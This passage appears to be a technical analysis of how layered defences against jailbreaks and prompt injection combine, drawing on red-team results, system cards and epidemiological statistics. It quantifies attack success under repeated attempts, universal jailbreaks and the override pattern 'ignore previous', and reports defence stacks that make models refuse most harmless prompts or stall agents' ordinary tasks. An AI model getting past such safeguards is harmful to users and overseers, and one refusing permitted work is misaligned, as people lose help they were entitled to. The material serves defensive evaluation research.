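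On Llama-2, the second method attributed only 34% of the overlap to difficulty, with phi falling from 0.285 to 0.187. Attacks on the unprotected Llama-2 succeeded on only about 15 behaviours in 100, so a few different outcomes between runs could change phi a lot. The model's three control values ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide for comparing pairs. A developer therefore cannot assume that the share of overlap due to difficulty in one model will hold for another.

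### What happened when layers faced the same prompts

To measure how often the layers fail on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from one round of searches and tested every layer on all of them. The likelihood filter and one of the probes had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. Two other layers blocked 7 and 30 of the 800 prompts, and the guard model blocked 786.

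So two layers can be perfectly correlated because neither had any effect. Testing the undefended model on the same prompts shows whether this happened, because an inactive layer's results also have a phi of 1 with the undefended model's results.

A layer can block many prompts and still add almost no protection. On Llama-2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its phi with the undefended model was 0.965. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, so the share of prompts blocked is a poor substitute for the attack success rate.

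### Success against the assembled stack

The table gives results for Vicuna, with 300 attempts against each stack. The estimate is the share of behaviours on which every layer failed when tested separately.

| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Two surface filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
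| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Surface filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest layer by about 7 percentage points, compared with the gain of about 17 estimated from the separate tests. With the guard included, so few attacks succeeded that the estimate and the measurement could hardly differ.

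The 47% estimate comes from intersecting the layers' results, so it already includes any overlap in the behaviours that the layers fail to protect. Ignoring correlation therefore can't be the reason it falls below the measured 57%. Multiplying the six layers' success rates, with the model's own refusals counted only once, gives 64%, somewhat above the measured figure.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers. For the pairs, however, the randomness of the search is enough to produce it. If two separate runs against the undefended model each succeed 74% of the time and have a phi of 0.62, both succeed on

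0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of behaviours. That is 7 points below the success rate of either run, although no safeguard is present. The estimates for the three pairs of ineffective layers were 65% to 67%. Each additional test lowers the intersection further, because one unlucky run is enough to remove a behaviour, so the same effect should be larger for six layers. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the layers interfere with each other, but it does show that the intersection is a misleading forecast.

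The result on Llama-2 was similar. Without the guard, the stack let through 6.3% of attacks, which was more than the estimated 1.3% and more than the 5.3% that its best single layer let through. The search never succeeded in 300 attempts against all seven layers.

### False refusals that no layer causes alone

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the stack on harmless prompts. By the union rule described earlier, a stack of filters should refuse exactly the prompts that at least one filter refuses.

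| | 100 harmless prompts | Second set of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Union of refusals in separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if layers refuse independently | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

On the first set, the layers' refusals overlapped, so the union of those refusals was well below the number predicted under independence. The assembled stack lost that advantage because it refused all 60 prompts in the union and another 23 that no layer had refused on its own. On the second set, the stack answered only 2 of the 400 prompts.

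(Counting the model's own refusals only once, as explained earlier, lowers the independent predictions to 68% and about 92%.)

The extra refusals probably come from the priming prompt and the aggregator, the two layers that change how the model generates its answer. Suppose the model refuses when its caution score for a request passes 10, and a harmless request starts at 5. If priming and the aggregator's changes to the prompt each add 3, neither is enough alone to cause a refusal, but together they bring the score to 11. Surface filters and probes can't raise the score because they only accept or reject the prompt.

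The results without the guard model support this explanation. The remaining six layers still refused 82% of the first set, compared with a union of 56%. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test the priming prompt and the aggregator as a pair, so they haven't shown directly that these two are responsible.

The complete stack offered a worse tradeoff than its best layer, the guard model. Alone, the guard model let through 3.0% of attacks and refused 26% of the first set of harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success to 2.3%, a difference that chance could explain, but raised false refusals to 83%.

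### Stacks that refuse much less

Layered defences can avoid such high refusal rates. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences and dropped combinations that reduced the quality of ordinary answers too much. Their strongest stack cut attack success by an average of 97.4% on two older models. On two newer small models, their three recommended combinations wrongly refused 1.2% to 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts.

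Their results also allow a rough check of the multiplicative rule. Two input guards cut attack success by 82.3% and two output guards by 83.7%, so 2.9% of the original successes should remain if the effects multiply. The measured figure was 5.4%. These are averages over several attacks and two models, so the rule need not hold exactly for them. Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded on undefended models and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences, so their figures are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts to the stack.

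Developers can also control false refusals for the system as a whole. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its first classifiers, reports testing many combinations of input and output thresholds and choosing one that kept the full system's false refusals within set limits. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. That figure isn't directly comparable with 83%, because most real conversations are further from dangerous subjects than benchmark prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on their successors, compares complete systems using human attackers and live traffic.

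Sometimes the overhead of combined defences is the sum of their separate overheads. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured four defences for an agent's stored memories when no attack was present. Two used no extra tokens, the units of text that models process, and the others used 1.5% and 3.0% more. All four together used 4.5% more, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But the two defences that used no extra tokens never blocked anything in this test, so they had little opportunity to interfere.

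### When a stack stops an agent from working

A defence that changes text can make an agent fail at a harmless task without refusing it, because the agent has to copy names, file numbers and instructions accurately between tools. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences against instructions hidden in material an agent retrieves. They ran the undefended agent and 65 defended versions on tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging.

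The table shows some of the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two columns give the results for 100 attacks tailored to each stack, first with the stack in place and then without it.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | n/a | n/a |
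| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Action checker and text cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The four-defence stack blocked every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks with it in place. An agent that can't complete its user's task often can't carry out an attacker's instructions either. When the attacks took the stack into account, it let through the same share as the combination of delimiters and a tool filter, and that combination had left the agent almost as useful as before.

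That pair shows that defences can also reinforce each other. Of 240 fixed attacks, 32 succeeded with no defence, 27 with delimiters alone, 10 with the tool filter alone and 1 with both. The multiplicative rule predicts about 8 successes for the two together, and the additive rule 5. These counts are small, and the pair still wasn't safe from tailored attacks.

The loss of usefulness in the four-defence stack is too large to come from the defences' separate effects. Each defence used alone lowered the agent's completion rate from 80%, to 67.5%, 72.5%, 57.5% and 72.5% respectively. If they caused failures independently, the agent should still complete about 40% of tasks. Even if no two defences broke the same task, the losses would total 50 points and leave 30%. The actual rate was 5%, so some failures must arise only when the defences are combined.

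Chen and colleagues examined the 38 failed tasks and reached a similar conclusion. They attributed 30 to interactions between defences and classified 6 as failures that a single defence also caused. The other 2 were unclear.

Two of the four defences, spotlighting and a cleaner, interfered with each other. Spotlighting adds markers to untrusted text. The cleaner removes text that looks like a command but skips strings shorter than eight characters. One task was to copy the title "Help me" into a file. The markers made the title long enough for the cleaner to check, and the cleaner removed "Help" as an instruction, so the agent wrote only "me". Reversing the order of the two defences fixed the problem.

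Some of the damage could be repaired. Keeping a record of where cleaned text had come from raised the four-defence stack's completion rate from 5% to 35%, and fixed attacks still never succeeded. Chen and colleagues then turned their repairs into general rules and gave them to a coding agent, which applied them to six new pairs of defences. The completion rate for harmless tasks rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when the agent had only the source code, though each pair was tested on only eight of these tasks.

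Task completion also depended on the main model. With the same four-defence stack, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50.0%, so the near-total failure on Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't hold for every model.

### Dependence on the model and the order of training

The same stack can even make one model safer and another more vulnerable. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate a simulated safety-critical control room. In one setting, a full set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points when the agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) finds that false refusals also depend on the combination of defence and model.

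When developers train several protections into one model, a later one can undo part of an earlier one. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models with pairs of defences for safety, privacy and fairness. In 57 of 144 combinations, the second defence improved its own target but weakened the first. On one Llama model, the same privacy training raised the rate of harmful answers from 46.7% to 51.0% after one kind of safety training, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% after another. Reversing the order of two defences could also change the result. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the 57 conflicts may not recur in another run.

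Most of these experiments used small or older models, and their percentages can't be applied to the strongest current systems. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models as complete systems and estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. The costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

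## How repeated attempts change the apparent benefit of a layer

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. The chance of at least one success rises with every attempt, with or without a given layer, so the layer's apparent benefit depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

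P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this formula to a layer that lowers the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1%.

| Attempts | Without the layer | With the layer | Absolute reduction | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 55.6 points | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63.4% | 36.6 points | 0.63 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.996% | 0.004 points | almost 1 | almost 0 |

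The absolute reduction peaks at about 71 percentage points after 25 attempts. It is smaller after far fewer attempts because most attackers fail even without the layer, and after far more because most succeed despite it.

As the number of attempts grows, the two ratios move in opposite directions. At 100 attempts, the layer seems to have lost most of its value when judged by relative risk, but seems more effective than it did with fewer attempts when judged by the odds ratio. The odds ratio is so small because the undefended model withstands all 100 attempts only 0.003% of the time, against 37% with the layer. Both ratios are hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

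### A scale on which the number of attempts cancels out

The formula can be rearranged so that k becomes a separate term. Taking the logarithm of the chance of failure gives ln(1 − P) = k × ln(1 − p). Reversing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

ln(−ln(1 − P)) = ln k + ln(−ln(1 − p)).

Statisticians call the left side the complementary log-log of P. On this scale, making ten times as many attempts adds ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the layer does. The number of attempts shifts both rates equally, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other.

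For the layer in the table, the difference is −2.35 at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts. Since e^2.35 is about 10.5, an attacker facing the layer needs about 10.5 times as many attempts to reach any given chance of success. An even chance takes 69 attempts with the layer, instead of 7 without it.

### From risk per attempt to effort

The average number of attempts up to and including the first success is 1/p. The layer raises it from 10 to 100, exactly the inverse of the relative risk for one attempt. (The factor is 10 here and 10.5 above because −ln(1 − p) is slightly larger than p. The two are almost equal when p is small.)

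If a second layer has a relative risk of 0.2 and the layers combine multiplicatively, the rate per attempt falls from 1% to 0.2% and the average effort rises from 100 attempts to 500. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the average effort by a fixed factor. In the earlier worked example, with rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 6%, the average effort is 1.25 attempts with neither layer, 2.5 with the first, 5 with the second and 16.7 with both, compared with the 10 attempts that the multiplicative rule predicts for both.

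Repeated attempts can reverse the sign of an interaction on the probability scale. At one attempt, the two layers together lowered the success rate by 26 points less than the sum of their separate reductions. Within ten independent attempts, the success rate is almost 100% with neither layer, 99.4% with the first alone, 89.3% with the second alone and 46.1% with both. The first layer alone therefore lowers the rate by 0.6 points and the second by 10.7, but together they lower it by 53.9, which is 42.6 points more than the sum.

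This doesn't contradict the rule that layers which only block can never do better than additive, because that rule applies to single attempts. In a series of ten, one attempt may get past the first layer and a different one past the second, while none gets past both. The series then succeeds against either layer alone but fails against the pair.

### When some requests are always refused

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success on every attempt, but some requests are usually much harder than others. Suppose the model always refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers the other 20% half the time. The average success rate is still 10% per attempt, but repeated attempts can succeed on at most 20% of the requests.

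Two different layers could lower that average to 1%. One cuts the chance of success on each vulnerable request from 50% to 5%. The other stops nine in ten of the vulnerable requests every time and has no effect on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Formula, p = 10% | No layer | Layer that makes each try harder | Layer that closes off most requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
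| 10 | 65.1% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 2.0% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these layers, but after 100 attempts one has stopped almost nothing and the other still stops 90% of what would otherwise succeed. If every request were equally risky, the layer with the lower failure rate at one attempt would also have the lower rate at any other number of attempts. When requests differ in risk, the ranking can change. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, and therefore recommends reporting failure rates at several numbers of attempts.

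*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) replaces the two groups with a continuous range. It treats each request's success probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, alpha and beta. For many attempts on one request, the chance that all fail is then approximately

C × k^(−alpha),

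where C is a constant that depends on both parameters. With an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 4.5, the average success rate is again 10%. About 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, and halving the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts. Under the simple formula, it takes only about seven more.

The simple formula remains correct for an attacker who picks a new request at random each time and would accept an answer to any of them, because only the average rate matters in that case. The formula is wrong for an attacker who wants one particular answer.

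Published results show this flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten, which is fairly close to the observed rate, but 99% within 100, which is far too high. On the complementary log-log scale, the formula adds 2.30 for each tenfold increase in attempts. Going from one attempt to ten added 2.14, but going from ten to 100 added only 0.89, which is what the formula predicts for 2.4 times as many attempts.

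VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, when the model was controlling a computer through its graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, success within 200 attempts would be practically certain under the formula, but the reported figure was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

Grading errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, 63% of requests will appear to succeed at least once in 100 attempts, even if none truly did. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unchanged requests and found a success rate of 100% using a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% using a language model to grade the answers, and 42% using an informal manual review.

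### Results from system cards

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, report attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts on the same scenario. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests of prompt injection against coding agents. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes that inspect the results of an agent's tool calls before the model acts on them. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on three scales.

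| | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success without probes | 2.68% | 67.5% (27 of 40 scenarios) |
| Success with probes | 0.39% | 27.5% (11 of 40 scenarios) |
| Probability scale: absolute reduction | 2.3 points | 40 points |
| Log scale: logarithm of the relative risk | −1.93 | −0.90 |
| Complementary log-log scale: change | −1.94 | −1.25 |

Over 200 attempts, the probes look about 17 times as useful as over one on the probability scale, but less than half as useful on the log scale. The complementary log-log scale should give the same result in both columns if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Its two values are closer than those on the other scales, but they still differ. A value of −1.94 means that the attacker needs about seven times as many attempts, and −1.25 means about 3.5 times as many.

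With only 40 scenarios, chance might explain the gap between those two figures, but it can't easily explain how few scenarios the attacker broke. If every scenario had the average risk, the attacker should have broken nearly all 40 without probes and about 22 with them. It actually broke 27 without probes and 11 with them.

Three other results show how much the two ways of counting can differ. The first two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the third from the Fable 5.1 card. The browser test used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The other two tests used only the probes.

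| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% and 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% and 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93% and 18.21% | 40 and 40 of 40 |

In the browser test, the absolute reduction doubled from 31 points for one attempt to 62 for ten. In the coding test, a 73-point reduction for one attempt disappeared within 200 attempts. If the coding scenarios were equally vulnerable, the average number of attempts needed to succeed would have risen only from 1.1 to 5.5, far below 200. A success rate of 100% also has no finite value on the complementary log-log scale, so the scenario counts can't be used to tell whether the probes had any effect.

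The equal-risk assumption fails most clearly in the computer-use result. The average success rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts amounts to 15 successes, all in one scenario. If the risk had been equal across scenarios, about nine of the 14 would be expected to have at least one success. The probes roughly halved the number of successes in the vulnerable scenario but did not eliminate them.

Scenario counts are also sensitive to luck, because a scenario counts as broken whether one of 200 attempts succeeds or 100 do. With probes on, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the computer-use test fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight.

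Another layer, a fallback to an older model, also affected the first coding result. In the Fable 5.1 card's tests, when a classifier flagged a request as hacking-related, Opus 4.8 could answer in place of Opus 5. Opus 4.8 served 57% of the Opus 5 requests that received a valid response. The July card, whose tests did not include this fallback, gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 0.56% without probes, a fifth of the rate in the Fable 5.1 card. The fallback is a more likely cause of the difference than a change in the attacks, because Claude Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, scored about 0.3% in both cards. The safeguard against hacking misuse thus seems to have made the system more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic is working on these interactions between classifiers. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better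 on every prompt injection test reported.

### Limits on the number of attempts

Anthropic describes 200 attempts by an attacker optimised on the test scenarios as deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Detection can preserve a layer's benefit. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker banned for good. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

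p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If d is 5%, a layer that lowers p from 10% to 1% lowers the attacker's eventual chance of success from 69% to 17%. Without bans, both chances would approach 100%.

In prompt injection, an attacker may aim the attempts at different people. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If agents read every copy, lowering the success probability p of each attempt from 10% to 1% reduces the expected number of victims from 100 to 10. The chance of at least one victim stays close to 100%, so it is the wrong measure when harm grows with each success.

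### A method that works on many requests

In the cases so far, each request needed its own successful attempt. With a universal jailbreak, most of the effort goes into finding the method, and using it on further requests takes little more.

Suppose an attacker wants answers to 500 requests. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, this takes about 5,000 attempts. A layer that lowers the chance to 1% should raise the total to 50,000. But if the attacker can find a method in 5,000 attempts that gets past the layer 80% of the time, the 500 answers take only another 625. The layer has raised the total number of attempts by about an eighth instead of tenfold, and anyone who learns the method avoids the search.

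The two risks therefore need separate measurements. In tests of its newer classifiers, Anthropic counted one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about five per million attempts. The company also reports that testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, whereas a public bounty programme for the first classifiers found one. Hours of searching are a more natural unit for the risk of a universal jailbreak. If testers found such jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 1,700 hours would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as about one every 570 hours.

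A reusable method also has to be reliable. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how often all k attempts on a request succeed, instead of at least one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that rate is p^k. Suppose a layer lowers a method's success rate from 90% to 50%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts falls only from 99.999% to 97%, but the chance that all five succeed falls from 59% to 3%. The layer therefore hinders someone who needs every answer to get through the first time far more than someone who needs only one answer and can retry.

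## How to test and report a joint effect

All four cells for a pair of layers need the same attacks, number of attempts, judge, model version, system prompt and request rate, because changing any of these can change the success rate.

An early version of Bhowmik's study of memory defences had a mismatch of this kind. It reported that one defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but the defended and undefended agents had run on different models. When Bhowmik ran the defended agent's model without the defence, the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points.

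### Two of the four cells

Anthropic measured jailbreak success rates of 4.4% with classifiers and 86% without them. The model had refusal training in both cases, so these results fill only two of the four cells. Suppose 98% of the same jailbreaks would succeed against a model with neither safeguard. The table shows three possible results for a model with classifiers but no refusal training.

| Success rate with classifiers alone (assumed) | Measured joint rate / log prediction | Interaction on the probability scale |
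|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 1.14 | +12.0 points |
| 5.0% | 1.00 | +11.4 points |
| 20% | 0.25 | −3.6 points |

In the top row, refusal training adds nothing once the classifiers are running. In the middle row, the two safeguards combine multiplicatively. In the bottom row, they reinforce each other. Refusal training alone stops only 12% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it stops 78% of the attacks that get past the classifiers. The published figures are consistent with all three rows.

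Anthropic could probably fill the missing cells. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes using "helpful-only" models, which were not trained to be harmless, to write training data for the classifiers. Running the jailbreaks against such a model, with and without the classifiers, would supply both missing rates, provided the model differs from the released one only in its refusal training.

### A full stack with extra controls

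*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) comes closer to a four-cell design. It uses small servers that imitate applications built on language models. One server has no defences. Another has a refusal filter that looks for eight patterns, such as "ignore previous". Another has budget controls, which cap answer length, restrict the choice of model and limit requests to five a second. The last has the full stack.

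An automated scanner sent each server 17 probes from five categories in the OWASP LLM Top 10, a community list of the main security risks to LLM applications.

| Findings | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
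| Excessive agency (open access to tools) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

A finding is one piece of evidence of a vulnerability, and one probe can produce several, so these totals aren't success rates. If we treat them as comparable counts, the log rule predicts 25 × 6 / 40 = 3.75 findings for the filter and the budget controls together. The full stack produced none, which looks like a better than multiplicative effect.

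But the full stack also required a login for the list of tools and removed credentials from text, and Maiorano tested neither control separately. The six findings on excessive agency survived both the filter and the budget controls, so a server with only those two layers would presumably still have had six. Six is 1.6 times the log prediction, and the filter would have added nothing to the budget controls.

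Even this overlap depends on how fast the scanner worked. It sent requests so quickly that the budget server rejected some jailbreaks for exceeding the rate limit, although it could not recognise them as jailbreaks. In another test, with 60 prompts and their paraphrases, the budget controls seemed to block at least 98% of requests at full speed, but they blocked none when Maiorano slowed the requests down. The two layers would therefore overlap much less against an attacker who sent requests slowly.

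Maiorano also put the full stack in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and measured the same block rates as with the filter alone. The grader counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the filter's stock phrase, "cannot help with that", or came with an error code. It could have missed refusals worded differently, so the result is weak evidence that Gemini's own training added nothing.

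Maiorano acknowledges that the design can't separate interactions from additive effects. Maiorano says this would take a full factorial test, which covers every combination of layers. For two layers, that means adding one server with only the filter and the budget controls. For larger stacks, Maiorano suggests a fractional factorial test, which covers a planned subset of the combinations. This takes less work, but to estimate some interactions, the tester has to assume that others are negligible.

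### How precisely 100 attempts measure an interaction

Suppose a tester runs 100 separate attacks for each of the four cells in the worked example, which have rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 6%. Each cell adds uncertainty to the estimated interaction, and the amount it adds depends on the scale.

| Scale | Variance from each cell | Estimate of the interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(1 − p) / n | 26 points | 11 to 41 |
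| Log | (1 − p) / (np) | ratio of 0.60 | 0.24 to 1.49 |
| Logistic | 1 / (np(1 − p)) | ratio of 1.53 | 0.49 to 4.84 |

To get an interval, the tester adds the four variances, takes the square root to get the standard error, and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the two ratios, the tester calculates the interval on the log scale and then converts its endpoints back to ratios. On the log scale, the variances are 0.0025, 0.015, 0.04 and 0.157, so the standard error is 0.463. The logarithm of the estimate, 0.6, is −0.511, so the interval is −0.511 ± 0.907, which converts to 0.24 to 1.49.

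Only the interval on the probability scale excludes the value for no interaction, which is 0 on that scale and 1 on the others. The main reason is that the measured rate of 6% is 26 percentage points from the additive prediction of −20%, but only 4 from the log prediction and 2 from the logistic one. With 100 attempts, those last two gaps are four attacks and two attacks.

The small number of joint successes also matters more for the ratios. The six attacks that got past both layers contribute 73% of the variance on the log scale and 52% on the logistic scale, but only 9% on the probability scale.

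Given the other three rates, the shortfall would be at least 20 points whatever the joint rate, so the additive result is not stronger evidence that the layers interfere with each other.

If these were the true rates, a tester would need about 640 attempts per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction on the log scale, and about 1,480 on the logistic scale. Dividing a total of 400 attempts unevenly, with 206 on the complete stack and 26 on the undefended model, narrows the log-scale interval slightly, to between 0.28 and 1.27.

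### Using the same attacks in every cell

These intervals are too wide if the tester runs the same 100 attacks in all four conditions. Some attacks are stronger than others, and using the same set in every condition removes the chance differences in attack strength that four separate samples would have.

Suppose both layers only block. The four rates then determine what happens to each group of attacks:

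| Attacks | Number |
|---|---|
| Fail without any layer | 20 |
| Either layer would stop them | 26 |
| Only the first layer stops them | 14 |
| Only the second layer stops them | 34 |
| Get past both layers | 6 |

For such layers, the interaction on the probability scale is the share of attacks that both layers would stop individually. This is a simple proportion, 26 out of 100, with a standard error of 4.4 points instead of 7.9.

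| Scale | Separate attacks in each cell | Same 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 11 to 41 points | 17 to 35 points |
| Log | 0.24 to 1.49 | 0.33 to 1.09 |
| Logistic | 0.49 to 4.84 | 0.76 to 3.09 |

The ratios still include 1, though the log-scale interval only just does.

If a layer rewrites prompts or changes the model's behaviour, the four rates no longer determine these groups, so the tester has to record every attack's result in every condition. The tester can then bootstrap the intervals, provided each attack's four results are resampled together.

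McNemar's test compares two cells using only the attacks whose result changed between them. In the example, adding the second layer to the first stops 34 attacks and lets no new ones through. Bhowmik used an exact version of this test because results changed on only 5 to 26 questions between conditions. Pairing was essential there because the undefended agent's accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 80.0% across conversations, and that variation would have hidden effects of a few points.

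Repeated or closely related attempts don't count as separate attacks. Bhowmik ran each condition three times and took a majority vote on each question, because repetition reduces noise but doesn't add questions. Maiorano's 300 paraphrases came from 60 original prompts, yet the reported intervals were calculated as if the paraphrases were 300 independent attempts, so they are probably too narrow. Resampling the 60 originals, each with all its paraphrases, would avoid this problem.

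Adaptive attackers write new prompts for each stack, so the tester can't pair results by prompt. The tester can still pair them by harmful behaviour if the attackers have the same budget in every condition, but the result then also reflects how well the attackers adapt.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the pair stops all 100 attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that none succeeds in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero successes in 100 attempts therefore give an upper bound of about 3% at the 95% level, and zero in 1,000 give about 0.3%. Maiorano uses Wilson's method, a common alternative that gives slightly higher bounds, such as 6% for zero successes in 60 attempts, compared with 5% from 3/n.

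An empty cell makes the usual calculations fail on the two ratio scales. With rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 0%, both ratios are zero, their logarithms are minus infinity, and the variance formulas divide by zero. Logistic regression software typically reports a very large negative coefficient for the product term, with a very large standard error. On the probability scale the shortfall is still 20 points, but the formula gives the empty cell zero variance, so the interval is slightly too narrow.

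A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to every cell. In this example, that gives a logistic ratio of 0.11, with an interval from 0.006 to 2.06. Adding a tenth instead of a half gives a ratio of 0.024, so the estimate depends mostly on the constant the analyst chose. Firth's penalised logistic regression gives the same estimate as adding a half when the model contains only the two layers and their product, and it can handle other predictors. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior has a similar influence, so the analyst has to state it.

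Ordinary bootstrapping doesn't help, because every sample drawn from 100 failures contains only failures. VanderWeele and Knol mention special resampling methods for low counts, but note that detecting an interaction generally takes a fairly large sample.

Comparing the upper bound with the predictions is often clearer. The log rule predicts a joint rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 16% from the uncertainty in the other three cells. The logistic rule predicts 4%, with an interval of 1.8% to 8.5%. An upper bound of 3% is good evidence that the pair does better than the log rule predicts, but it doesn't establish that the pair does better than the logistic rule predicts.

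### What epidemiologists report

Since 2007, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* has recommended that epidemiologists report the separate effect of each exposure and their joint effect, in one table if possible, so that readers can assess interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales. In its worked example on venous thrombosis, the odds ratio was 3.7 for oral contraceptives alone, 6.9 for the factor V Leiden mutation alone, and 34.7 for both together. The joint effect was larger than both the additive prediction of 9.6 and the multiplicative prediction of about 26.

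That study compared patients with healthy controls, so it didn't measure absolute risks directly. VanderWeele and Knol prefer the table to show the actual risks when a study has them, as a red-team test always does.

The EQUATOR Network's *12b. Statistical methods*, an online version of one part of STROBE, refers to a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, also prefer that scale for public health. They read STROBE and CONSORT, the equivalent guideline for randomised trials, as recommending both absolute and relative measures, but STROBE only advises authors to consider translating relative risks into absolute ones where relevant.

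Published studies often fall short of this guidance. *When One Depends on the Other* (Knol, Egger and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 225 studies from leading medical and epidemiology journals, nearly all published before STROBE. Of these, 138 examined interaction, but only 15 of the 138 (11%) gave enough information to judge it on both scales. Only three mentioned the additive scale, and 25 reported only a p-value or a statement about significance for the interaction.

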